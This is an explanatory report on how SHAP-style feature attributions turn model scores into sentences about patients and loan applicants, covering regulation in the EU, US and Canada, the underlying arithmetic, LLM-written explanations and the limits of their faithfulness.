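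The people who check a hospital's models have more use for this information than its nurses do. ONC's first reason would be a good one only if nurses were the intended readers. Stanford's team could compare its own results for the deterioration index with Epic's only because Epic had reported a figure. A hospital that doesn't know what population a model was trained on, or how well it did there, has to start its own evaluation from scratch. Better patient outcomes would be a poor measure of whether the cards help with this evaluation.

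If ONC removes the requirements, the FDA's guidance will probably be the main source of pressure on developers to describe their data and validation in plain language. That pressure is strongest on companies that don't want their product treated as a device.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives some duties to the company that builds a high-risk system and others to the people who oversee it. Those duties will have little practical force until the Act's postponed requirements for high-risk systems take effect.

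Article 13 requires the builder to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The builder must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its level of accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. The instructions must describe any features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable", so Article 13 does not clearly require every high-risk system to come with attributions. An attribution can help a user interpret an individual score, but the accuracy and group figures have to come from testing.

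Article 14, on human oversight, requires the builder to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves oddly, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. On interpretation, the article refers to the "interpretation tools and methods available", which fairly describes an attribution display.

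An attribution can also help practitioners decide when to override a score, for instance with the stable, chronically ill patients at the Mayo Clinic whose scores stayed high. If the display shows that extra oxygen is keeping a patient's score high, and the nurse knows that he has used the same amount of oxygen at home for years, she has a good reason to discount the score.

An attribution is much less useful when a score is misleadingly low. A nurse may be worried by something that isn't among the model's inputs, such as a patient suddenly becoming frightened, and the attribution can't show it. She has to know what the model leaves out, and that information belongs in the system's instructions because it is a limitation of the whole system.

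### What a bank supervisor needs to know

In April 2026 the three US federal banking agencies replaced the guidance on model risk that banks had followed since 2011. They also withdrew a 1997 document on how to examine credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new text, published as the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, covers traditional statistical models and AI models, including those that score loan applicants, but excludes generative AI and agentic AI (which can take actions on its own). The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

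Supervisors want the bank to be able to show that the model is sound, and they describe several kinds of evidence for this. The lender's sample sentence from the last section, which divides an applicant's shortfall among her address, debts and job, shows how much of each kind of evidence a single attribution can provide.

The first kind is about *design*. The bank should state the model's purpose clearly at the start, document the main choices and assumptions, and have someone assess whether they make sense. This is easiest when there is a theory to assess. For other models, the agencies write, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. This is the guidance's only mention of interpretability, and attributions could be one such measure. A checker who sees that a recent change of phone number counted heavily against one applicant has a reason to investigate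 that feature. But the explanation for one applicant would not show her how the model treats phone numbers in general, or why the developers included them.

The agencies also expect a critical look at the data, including their quality and relevance. The sample sentence lists three facts about the applicant, but it doesn't show whether the lender's records of past borrowers are accurate or whether those borrowers resemble current applicants.

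*Testing* means checking whether the model performs as intended. The bank compares the model's outputs with what actually happened, for instance in cases or time periods that the developers did not use to build it. An attribution cannot help with this. Suppose the lender's model is useless, so that people with 35 points repay as often as people with 78. The sentence would still give the same three percentages, because they divide up a gap of 43 points and do not depend on who repays.

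The same problem affects *monitoring*. The agencies want banks to monitor a model for as long as they use it, because customers, products and markets change. If a recession doubled the default rate among people with 35 points, the lender would need to recalibrate its model or adjust its cutoff, but the applicant's sentence would stay the same.

A large collection of attributions would be more useful here. If time at address used to account for a tenth of the average refused applicant's gap and now accounts for a third, either the applicants or the data have changed, and the bank should find out which. The bank would still need repayment records to know whether the model had got worse.

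Finally, users need to understand a model's *limitations*. The agencies warn that even a sound model can be risky if a bank applies it to something it was not built for. For example, a lender might use a model built on salaried borrowers to score freelancers. The software would still calculate each freelancer's percentages, but the loan officer could not tell from them that the model was built for a different group.

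Models are harder for a bank to check when it buys them, because the vendor may not share the code, data or methodology. The agencies still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand a bought model's design, development data and performance, and to keep checking its results. If the vendor supplied only the reasons for each applicant's decision, the bank could not do most of this.

Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, has a similar list in its Guideline E-23, which was published in September 2025 and takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers AI models as well as older kinds, from design through review, deployment and monitoring to retirement. It applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, whereas the US agencies aim their guidance mainly at the largest banks. OSFI expects more work where the risk is greater. Here too, an attribution for one case could help a reviewer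 spot something odd, but the rest of the evidence has to come from other sources.

### Must a bank be able to explain its model?

None of this quite settles whether a bank may use a model that it can test but not explain. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) address this question in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which is part of the Bank for International Settlements and advises financial supervisors worldwide. They point out that existing rules on model risk rarely mention explainability explicitly, but that many of their requirements, such as documentation and independent validation, are hard to meet for a model nobody can explain.

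Asking for more attributions is not an easy way out. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that the usual techniques, SHAP among them, can be inaccurate and unstable, and can mislead. They suggest that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank manages the extra risk, for example with closer monitoring and human oversight. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, they think supervisors might need to restrict the use of hard-to-explain models to certain kinds of exposure. This seems a sensible place to be stricter, since an error there could threaten the bank itself. (A refused applicant might feel that her loan deserves the same caution.)

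The US agencies' April guidance sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face "supervisory criticism" for departing from it, although the agencies can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The agencies argue that the same model can pose different risks at different banks, depending on what it is used for and how much money is at stake, so a single list of required checks would be too much for some banks and too little for others.

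The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, made a related argument in a November framework for its examiners. The OCC suggests judging risk by the consequences of failure instead of technical sophistication. A simple rule-based program that can move money may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. The OCC also expects to update the framework regularly because the technology is changing fast. This approach has some merit, because if the agencies had required a SHAP chart for every model, banks would now be producing many charts that are unreliable according to the Financial Stability Institute's paper.

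Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, thinks the OCC has left too much to the banks. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group said on 23 November that the framework fails to address the risk that models will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. Its AI director, Evan LeFlore, asked how a bank that can't explain a refusal can "claim its processes are credible". His colleague Phillip Basil said that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and that it is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

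Basil seems to be right about the inconsistency. The OCC tells examiners that banks need not define a separate appetite for AI risk. But according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), one component of the framework has the board and senior management setting a separate appetite. ("Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for AI in general.) Basil's point about boards is weaker, because the same component gives them a role, though only as something they "may" do.

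In a footnote, the OCC says the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems, and that the April principles apply to other models. An ordinary credit-scoring model therefore comes under the April guidance, so the main complaint, about unexplained refusals, is partly directed at the wrong document. Regulation B still requires lenders to give refused applicants specific and accurate reasons, whatever either document leaves out.

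But the criticism is stronger against the April guidance than against the framework. In the guidance, the agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and their examples are problems for the bank, such as losses and misstated accounts. The text does not mention fair lending. A model that wrongly turned away thousands of good applicants might cost a bank very little, so a bank that followed the guidance faithfully might give it little attention. The agencies have also given up the threat of supervisory criticism, which might have made a reluctant bank check its models more carefully.

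The agencies may still add to the April guidance. The OCC announced it in *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) and said there that the agencies planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI. State regulators have started to fill in some of the detail. According to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026), they supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

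In a separate report, also from November, Better Markets called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models. LeFlore's question conflates the two. A bank could explain each refusal accurately and still be using a model that predicts badly or treats one group unfairly. It could also struggle to explain individual refusals even though it had tested its model thoroughly. For a supervisor, the audits would be much more useful than the explanations.

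## How does a model's score become a sentence about named conditions?

When a hospital tells a doctor that "heart failure accounts for 57% of this patient's excess risk", its analysts have made several choices that the doctor doesn't see. They chose someone to compare the patient with, divided the score among the model's features, combined features that seemed to belong together, turned the results into percentages, picked the ones worth mentioning and put them into words. Any of these steps can change which condition comes first, or how large its share looks, even if the patient and the model stay the same.

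A small invented model makes the steps easier to follow. It gives a patient's risk of readmission, in percentage points, as

5 + 10*H* + 5*K* + 20*HK*

where *H* is 1 if the patient has heart failure and 0 if not, and *K* does the same job for kidney disease. A patient with neither condition scores 5. Heart failure alone takes the score to 15, and kidney disease alone takes it to 10. A patient with both scores 40, because the last term adds another 20 points when the two occur together.

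### Choosing a reference case

A patient's risk is "excess" only relative to a reference case. Here the reference is a patient who has neither condition, so the excess is 40 − 5 = 35 points. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other common reference cases: an artificial case with every feature set to zero, the population average, or a sample of the people whose records the developers used to build the model. Changing the reference case can change the numbers for the same patient.

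The analysts also need a way to run the model with a feature "absent", since most models need a value for every input. In the invented example, they can use the reference patient's values. If the reference case is a whole population, they can average the model's output over the absent feature's values among all patients, or only among patients who share the features held fixed. The two averages differ when features tend to occur together. Suppose a fifth of all patients have kidney disease, but half of those with heart failure do. For a patient known only to have heart failure, the risk is 20 using the first average and 27.5 using the second. The second method attributes part of kidney disease's effect to heart failure.

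Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution depends on assumptions like these. They think that when two methods disagree about the same prediction, it is usually a mistake to ask which is correct, because the answer depends on which mathematical properties one wants.

### Dividing the score among the features

One way to measure each condition's contribution is to start from the reference patient, add the conditions one at a time and see how much the score rises each time, though the results depend on the order in which the conditions are added.

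| Order | Heart failure adds | Kidney disease adds |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure first | 15 − 5 = 10 | 40 − 15 = 25 |
| Kidney disease first | 40 − 10 = 30 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Average | 20 | 15 |

Whichever condition comes second gets all 20 extra points for having both. Averaging over the two orders gives heart failure 20 points and kidney disease 15, which add up to the 35-point excess. These averages are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players.

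With more features there are more orders to average over. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the general formula, which for a feature *j* is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here *d* is the number of features, *S* is any set of features that leaves out *j*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The Σ means that we add up the results for every such set, including the empty one. *v(S)* is the model's average output when the features in *S* have the person's own values and the rest come from the reference case. The second bracket is the change in the score when *j* is added to the set. The first bracket weights that change by the proportion of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *j*. The exclamation mark means a factorial (3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! counts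 as 1).

For heart failure, the only two sets to consider are the empty set and the set containing kidney disease, and each has a weight of ½. So heart failure's Shapley value is ½ × (15 − 5) + ½ × (40 − 10) = 20.

Shapley values add up to the difference between the person's output and the reference output, so firms can present them as shares of a whole. The formula also splits joint effects evenly. Each condition gets 10 of the 20 points that come from having both, on top of the 10 or 5 points it adds by itself. The split is even because the formula gives equal weight to every order in which the conditions could be added, not because of anything about the patient.

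Each additional feature doubles the number of sets. A model with 30 features has about 537 million sets for each feature, so SHAP software usually either estimates the values from a sample of sets or uses a shortcut that works for one type of model.

### Risk, log-odds or a yes-or-no decision

Many models, including logistic regressions like the Epic index, add up their features' contributions on a scale called log-odds, then convert the total into a risk. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Analysts can calculate attributions on the log-odds scale or the risk scale. The choice makes little difference for the patient with both conditions. On the log-odds scale, heart failure gets 59% of the excess and kidney disease gets 41%.

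The choice of scale can matter much more when the reference case is a population. Suppose a lender's model uses one feature, debt. Half of the lender's applicants have low debts and a 1% risk of default, and the other half have high debts and a 50% risk. An applicant whose log-odds are halfway between those of the two groups has a risk of about 9%. On the log-odds scale, her debts contribute nothing, because her log-odds equal the average. But the average risk is 25.5%, so on the risk scale her debts lower her risk by about 16 percentage points.

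*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) compares attributions for the log-odds, the risk and the final yes-or-no decision in models with two features. For the same model and the same person, the three attributions can differ in the baseline, in whether a feature pushes the output up or down, and in which feature matters most. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also shows that the ranking of features by importance can change between log-odds and probability.

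Attributions for the decision can differ greatly from attributions for the score. If the hospital flags anyone whose risk is above 30%, neither condition is enough alone, so each gets half the credit for the flag. If the hospital lowers the cutoff to 12%, heart failure alone is enough and kidney disease alone is not, so heart failure gets all the credit. The attribution for the score is 57% and 43% with either cutoff.

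A doctor asking why the hospital flagged this patient, or an applicant asking why a bank refused her, might prefer the attribution for the decision. But these numbers jump at the cutoff, and Kumar and Chandran point out that a tiny change in a person's data can then change the explanation a lot.

A percentage in a sentence about risk should be calculated on the risk scale. Analysts like log-odds because, in a logistic regression, each feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, whatever the person's other features are. But an analyst who calculates 59% on the log-odds scale and writes "59% of the excess risk" has made a mistake, though a small one here.

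### Grouping features under one name

A real readmission model may have several features related to heart failure, such as a diagnosis code, a prescription and a lab result, instead of a single feature for it. Someone has to combine them before the hospital can name the condition.

Grouping features can change which reason ranks first. Suppose a lender's model has three debt features, each of which adds 8 points to an applicant's risk, and one income feature that adds 10. Income comes first if the lender lists all four separately, but debt comes first, with 24 points, if it combines the debt features. The lender's choice might therefore affect whether the applicant works on her income or her debts.

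There is a good case for combining related features. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) explain in *groupShapley* that when several features carry much the same information, the Shapley formula spreads their joint contribution among them, so a reader sees many small numbers and may miss something important. They suggest grouping features either by practical meaning or by how strongly they are related in the data. They add that there is no gold standard for grouping, and that explaining the same prediction with several different groupings may be informative.

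Some features fit in more than one group. Suppose heart failure's 20 points consist of 14 from a diagnosis code and 6 from a prescription for diuretics, which doctors also prescribe for kidney disease. If an analyst moves the prescription to the kidney group, kidney disease leads by 21 points to 14, or 60% to 40%. Both groupings add up correctly, and a doctor shown only one would have no reason to suspect that the other exists.

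The analysts can also calculate a group's contribution in two ways, which sometimes give different results. They can add up the Shapley values of the group's members, or treat the group as a single feature and apply the formula again. Suppose that high card balances, a recent loan and a new job add 12 points to an applicant's risk, but only when all three are present. If the analysts treat them as three separate features, each gets 4 points, so the two debt features together get 8, or two-thirds of the total. If they treat debt as one feature, debt and the new job get 6 points each, so debt's share is only half.

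Jullum and colleagues prove that the two methods agree when the groups are statistically independent and the model adds up their effects. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) shows that, for a Shapley measure of importance, joint effects between two features cancel out of the difference between the methods, but those that involve three or more can remain. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the adding-up method, because its results are not generally proper Shapley values and it takes longer. With 50 features in 5 groups, working with the groups reduces the calculation by a factor of more than ten trillion.

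### Features that people recognise

A model's inputs are often in a form that suits software. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, describe the trouble this caused in five fields where they had built or explained models. In one of these fields, child welfare, screeners used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide whether to investigate a report of possible abuse. The model was a regression, a simple type, but it had more than 400 features. When the team showed screeners each feature's contribution, most of the confusion and distrust came from the features themselves, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE".

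The paper distinguishes several properties that people tend to group together when they call a feature "interpretable". A feature is *readable* if its name contains no unfamiliar codes, and *human-worded* if it is phrased the way its users would naturally say it. For example, screeners preferred "the child has no siblings" to a statement about siblings marked FALSE. A feature is *understandable* if it refers to something in the real world that users can reason about. Age qualifies, but the logarithm of humidity may not. A feature is *meaningful* if users have reason to think it is related to the outcome. One screener saw no such reason when two missing parental birth dates lowered a family's score considerably, "which I can't imagine is protective".

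Some users also want to see the original data. Clinicians predicting complications after heart surgery found some averages less useful than the underlying signals, such as the patient's pulse over time.

Zytek and colleagues therefore recommend converting features back into users' terms before showing an explanation. Developers can undo mathematical scaling, mark values that the software filled in, and replace numerical ages with categories such as "infant" and "toddler". They can also add up closely related counts, such as the child welfare model's separate counts of referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse.

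These recommendations come more from the team's experience than from a controlled comparison, but they plausibly help. Rewording the sibling feature loses no information, but combining the referral counts can hide opposing effects. If one kind of referral raised the score by 6 points and another lowered it by 2, the reader would see only a rise of 4. A developer who left out the missing birth dates because screeners found them odd would also be hiding the sort of feature that a model checker should investigate.

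### Percentages and reasons

Once the analysts have the points for each condition, they need to choose which total to use for the percentages. Heart failure contributes 20 of the 35 excess points (57%) and kidney disease contributes 15 (43%). As shares of the whole 40-point score, they are 50% and 37.5%, and the remaining 12.5% is the 5 points that the reference patient also has. Both sets of percentages are correct, but an analyst could easily drop the word "excess" and wrongly write that heart failure accounts for 57% of the patient's risk.

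Features that lower the risk make percentages awkward. Suppose the patient also has a follow-up visit booked, which takes 10 points off. The excess is now 25 points, of which heart failure accounts for 80%, kidney disease for 60% and the visit for minus 40%. These add up to 100%, but few readers would know how to interpret them. The hospital could count only the features that raise the risk, which gives 57% and 43% again. But those would no longer be shares of the excess, and the doctor wouldn't be told about the visit.

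The analysts then decide which conditions to mention. Researchers often take the three or four largest contributions, whether they raised or lowered the score. That makes sense for describing a score but is risky for explaining a refusal, since the largest contributions may have favoured the applicant. A lender writing an adverse action notice needs the largest contributions that counted against the applicant.

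### How one lender does it

Upstart's *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices* describes how the US lender turns SHAP values into the reasons in its notices. It is the company's own account and gives no error rates.

For each applicant it turns down, Upstart calculates a SHAP value for every feature. It adds these values up within predefined groups of similar features and ranks the groups by how much they counted against the applicant. In its worked example, the model uses three features about credit inquiries: the number in the last six months, the number of days in the last 30 with at least one inquiry, and the total number on file. All three go into a group called something like "Recent Inquiries". If that group is one of the main reasons for the refusal, the notice says that the applicant's credit report shows a high number of recent inquiries.

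Upstart then checks whether the statement gives the right direction. High balances usually count against people, but a complex model might count low balances against a particular applicant, and "balances too high" would then be false. The company calculates a "D-score" for how well the applicant's own figures match the wording, and chooses a different statement if they contradict it. This goes further than Regulation B requires, and would help the applicant whose notice said only "age of automobile". But as Upstart describes it, the D-score only compares the wording with the applicant's data. An applicant can have high balances that didn't lower her score, so a good match doesn't prove that the stated direction is right.

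Notices treat missing data separately. If an applicant did not state her savings and the omission counted against her, the notice cites a "lack of information" about savings instead of "current savings", which would suggest that she had too little. This seems an improvement, because she can fix the problem by sending a bank statement.

Upstart also said that by the end of 2024 it would start using language software to group features by meaning and a large language model (LLM) to draft the message for each group. A person would then review and refine each draft.

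### Letting a language model write the explanation

Researchers have gone further and had LLMs write a separate explanation for each person. In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o a list of features with their values and SHAP contributions, a line about what the model predicts, and an instruction to turn these into readable prose. For a house-price model, the explanation might be that 2,090 square feet of living space raised the predicted price by about $16,400. Writing and marking each explanation cost less than half a cent.

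A second copy of GPT-4o, the "Grader", marked the results. With the simplest prompt, every explanation got full marks for accuracy and completeness, but the prose was long and not in the style the team wanted. Adding five handwritten examples improved the style but cut the share marked accurate to about 78%. Using one handwritten example and three that the Grader had approved raised it to 95%. Some of the lost marks were probably grading errors. In the best settings, the Grader marked every explanation for one malware detector inaccurate, apparently because the explanations used words like "larger" and it had no averages to check them against.

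The examples also show how much the wording can change the claim. In one style, a smaller living area "reduces its predicted price by about $12,000". Another style makes a claim about the house rather than the prediction: "This house is cheaper because it has less above ground living space". Explanations in the second style got full marks for accuracy in the best settings, because the Grader checked only the features' values, contributions and directions. The sentence about heart failure has the same weakness as the second style.

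*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced "SHAPstories", in which an LLM turns SHAP values into a story about how the model reached its prediction. Later work from the University of Antwerp tested how closely such stories follow the SHAP values. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five LLMs each explain 400 unfavourable outcomes from models for credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission. Each explanation had to cover the three features with the largest SHAP values.

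| LLM | Correct value | Correct direction | Correct order | Top three features mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.9% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 99.6% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 97.0% |

Errors of direction are the most worrying, since they can lead an applicant to change something that was helping her. Of these errors, 86% presented a favourable feature as a reason for the bad outcome. In the German credit data, for example, having no checking account counterintuitively counted in the applicant's favour, and GPT-4o mini never described it correctly. The two small models misdescribed more than half of all favourable features, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

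In a third of the student cases, all three of the largest contributions were favourable, so the LLM had to explain a bad outcome using only features in the student's favour. Two of the LLMs invented problems, and students who had never failed a class read that they had "faced challenges in the past". A selection step that gave the LLM the features that counted against the student would have prevented much of this.

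GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men, even though sex itself made no difference to the errors. The gap arose because more women than men had one to five years of work experience. That level of experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini got this direction wrong in 37 of 39 cases.

LLMs also left features out of their explanations. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew a law applicant's race and sex, it added a disclaimer that they had played no part in the decision for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants. Explanations were limited to 250 words, and those with a disclaimer mentioned less than half as many of the applicant's other features as those without one. In *NEURON* (2026), the features mentioned in LLM-written clinical explanations made up 94% of the total size of the SHAP contributions.

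People make mistakes at this task too. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) wrote 60 explanations and got about 97% of the directions right, much the same as the four LLMs they tested. They then gave the LLMs values with the direction of every contribution reversed, so that scoring goals appeared to hurt a football team's chance of an award. The LLMs changed between 15% and 31% of the directions back to what common sense suggests. These inputs were deliberately absurd, but a model's real behaviour can also be surprising, and a checker most needs an accurate description of it when it is.

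Checking and rewriting explanations helps a good deal. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) tested this on 100 explanations, 31 of which had at least one error. This was the worst of four batches, chosen to leave room for improvement. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the claims from each explanation, a simple program compared them with the SHAP values, and another copy rewrote the text. After two rounds, only three explanations still had errors. When He and Martens added an LLM to make the text flow better, at least 25 still had errors after two rounds. This LLM sometimes suggested changing the order of the features, or even reversing a feature's effect to make more sense. Explanations with eight features also contained more errors than those with four.

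Newer LLMs would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But a hospital doesn't need an LLM for a sentence as simple as the one about heart failure. It can put the name and the percentage into a fixed template, which won't reverse a direction because the result seems odd. An LLM is more useful for explaining *why* a feature might matter, which is also the hardest part to check. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues' automatic method for detecting unreasonable explanations of this kind worked on isolated sentences but not reliably on the LLMs' own text. Their accuracy tests also assume that the SHAP values are right, so even a perfect score would only show that the words match the numbers.

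## Does the sentence describe the model correctly?

A hospital can report a SHAP value correctly and still give a doctor the wrong idea of its model. The invented model in the last section scores a patient with heart failure and kidney disease at 40 points, and a patient with neither at 5. For that model, the sentence "Heart failure accounts for 57% of this patient's excess risk" is arithmetically correct. How the doctor interprets the sentence determines whether it is also faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model behaves for this patient.

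### Taking a condition away

If heart failure were not in the patient's record, the excess would shrink by 30 points, because a patient with only kidney disease scores 10. Many readers would expect it to shrink by 57%, or 20 points. Removing kidney disease instead would lower the score by 25 points, although its share was 15. The two drops add up to 55 points, more than the whole 35-point excess, because the model adds 20 points for having both conditions, and removing either one takes away all 20.

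The 57% is calculated correctly. It is the average of 29%, the figure if the analysts add heart failure first, and 86%, the figure if they add it last. Shapley values give an exact answer to how to divide the excess fairly between conditions that partly work together. A doctor who wonders what heart failure is doing to the score is probably asking something other than how to divide the excess.

The problem does not arise in a model with no joint effects. If the model were 5 + 20*H* + 15*K*, the patient would still score 40 and the shares would still be 20 and 15, but removing heart failure would lower the score by exactly 20. This is a good defence of the percentages, because many deployed models simply add up their features.

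It works less well for sentences about risk, because joint effects appear when a logistic regression converts log-odds into a risk. Suppose a patient with neither condition has a 5% risk, and each condition multiplies the odds by four. The risk is then about 17% with one condition and 46% with both. Each condition gets half the excess, about 20 points, but removing either one lowers the risk by 28 points.

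A percentage can also overstate the effect of removing a condition. Suppose a model adds 20 points if a patient has heart failure, kidney disease or both. For a patient with both, the attribution gives each condition 10 points, but removing only one wouldn't change the prediction. So a doctor who knows only the percentages can't tell whether they overstate or understate the effect of removing a condition.

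### Compared with whom?

Suppose the hospital's kidney ward uses its own typical patient, who has kidney disease but no heart failure, as the reference case. That patient scores 10, so the excess is now 30 points, and heart failure receives all of it. Kidney disease gets nothing because both patients have it.

"Heart failure accounts for 100% of the excess risk" is just as correct as the 57% version. But a doctor who did not know about the reference could easily conclude that kidney disease made no difference to the score, even though removing it would lower the score by 25 points. Adding the clause "compared with a kidney patient who does not have heart failure" would prevent most of the confusion.

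In lending, too, the largest reason for a lower score can depend on the comparison group, even when everyone in that group passed. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a simulated applicant who recently fell seriously behind on payments and is using 53% of her available credit. When she is compared with a broad sample of people who only just passed, her missed payments are the largest reason for her lower score. With no change to her or the model, her credit use becomes the largest reason when she is compared with passing applicants whose payment histories are more like hers and who use 27% of their credit on average.

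If the sentence named only the main reason, the comparison group would determine which part of her file an applicant checked. The contributions could add up correctly with either group, so a correct total isn't evidence that the lender chose a sensible one.

### Features that overlap

Recorded facts about people often overlap. A credit file may contain the number of late accounts, the number of very late accounts and the amount overdue, which tend to rise and fall together. This makes it hard for analysts to separate their contributions. In an extreme case, two features might record the same missed payment while the lender's model uses only the first.

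Suppose a model uses only one of two perfectly correlated features. If analysts fill in an absent feature by averaging over everyone's values, the feature the model uses gets all the credit. If they average only over people who match the applicant on the other feature, each feature gets half, and the applicant reads about a feature the model never used. Regulation B favours the first method here, because the reasons given to the applicant must be factors the model actually scored.

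But the first approach often involves scoring people who could not exist. Card balance, credit limit and the percentage of credit in use are linked by simple arithmetic, so changing one alone produces an impossible applicant. The training data contains no such applicants, so the model's scores for them may be meaningless. Günther and colleagues studied a case where two features are always equal. Two models can then give every real applicant the same score and still have different SHAP values, because they score impossible applicants differently. For one family of models, they proved that SHAP values in this case give no information about how the model scores real people.

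One remedy is to group the overlapping features. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, did this for a simulated applicant with several overdue accounts. When they calculated ten features separately, three measures of late payment got 31%, 29% and 17%, and the age of her oldest account got 27%. When they combined the late-payment measures into one feature, and grouped balances, credit use and inquiries in the same way, late payment got 76% and account age 30%. The last two figures add up to more than 100% because her balances counted slightly in her favour. Grouping also means scoring fewer impossible applicants.

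### Methods that disagree

SHAP is only one way to attribute a score. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, applied four methods to the same model's prediction about the same person, using a standard dataset for predicting income. One version of SHAP gave the first of the twelve features a large contribution, while a method based on counterfactual explanations gave the ninth feature the most. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the typical correlation between two methods' rankings was below 0.5. (A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relationship.)

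Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. LIME, for example, fits a straight-line approximation to the model near the applicant's data, whereas SHAP compares the applicant with a reference population. A lender that said which method it had used and what that method measures would not be misleading anyone, but few refused applicants could do much with the information.

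The accuracy of these methods is hard to compare on real data because nobody knows the right answer. For *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026), who works at the credit company Credit Karma, created data with 20 features, most of which had nothing to do with the outcome. Katakam then trained neural networks on the data and measured the share of weight each method gave to the irrelevant features. SHAP gave them 16% on the simplest of three tasks, and 41% and 50% on the others. LIME gave them 17%, 62% and 63% on the same tasks.

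Those figures don't quite show that SHAP misdescribed the networks, because Katakam took the right answers from the rule that generated the data rather than from the networks themselves. On the harder tasks the networks had fitted their training data perfectly, so they may well have learned to use some of the irrelevant features, which a faithful explanation would then have to mention. The method that gave the least weight to irrelevant features was also Katakam's own. On two real datasets, about income and credit card default, five methods produced overall rankings of features that scored almost equally well. That test averages over everyone in the data, so it is not much of a guide to an individual applicant's explanation.

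### Models that agree on the decision

A lender could often have chosen a different model that was about as accurate. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) tested how much this choice affects the reasons people get, using 24 datasets from fields such as health, finance and criminal justice. On each dataset, the study trained four models built from decision trees and one logistic regression, then kept only the test cases on which all five gave the same yes-or-no answer, which was 68% of cases on average.

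In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons between two models, the rankings of features by SHAP value had a correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. The differences extended to the highest-ranked features, since the two models had different features in their top three in 77% of comparisons.

The consequences are clearest in two of the datasets. For defendants whom both models rated likely to reoffend, one tree-based model's main factor was prior convictions, at 38%, and the logistic regression's was age, at 42%. In the income data, the logistic regression's main factors were education, sex and age, while the tree-based model's were marital status, relationship and occupation. The tree-based model could still have been using sex indirectly, because "relationship" in that dataset records whether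 someone is a husband or a wife. An auditor who read only that model's list might conclude that sex had played little part.

The study describes these models as having identical predictions, but it only required them to give the same yes-or-no answer. Two models can both refuse an applicant even if one puts her risk at 55% and the other at 95%. SHAP normally describes the score behind the answer, so different attributions may accurately describe models that differ. If two models gave the same score to every possible person, their Shapley values would also be identical, provided the analysts used the same reference and method.

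The size of the effect is also uncertain. Thackshanaramana used one SHAP algorithm for the tree-based models and another for the logistic regression, which may account for part of the gap between them. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for all the models on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. In another experiment, pairs of models of the same type always agreed perfectly, which Thackshanaramana takes as proof that the type of model causes the disagreement. But these pairs differed only in their random seed, and the tree-based software makes no random choices by default, so the experiment probably compared each tree-based model with a copy of itself.

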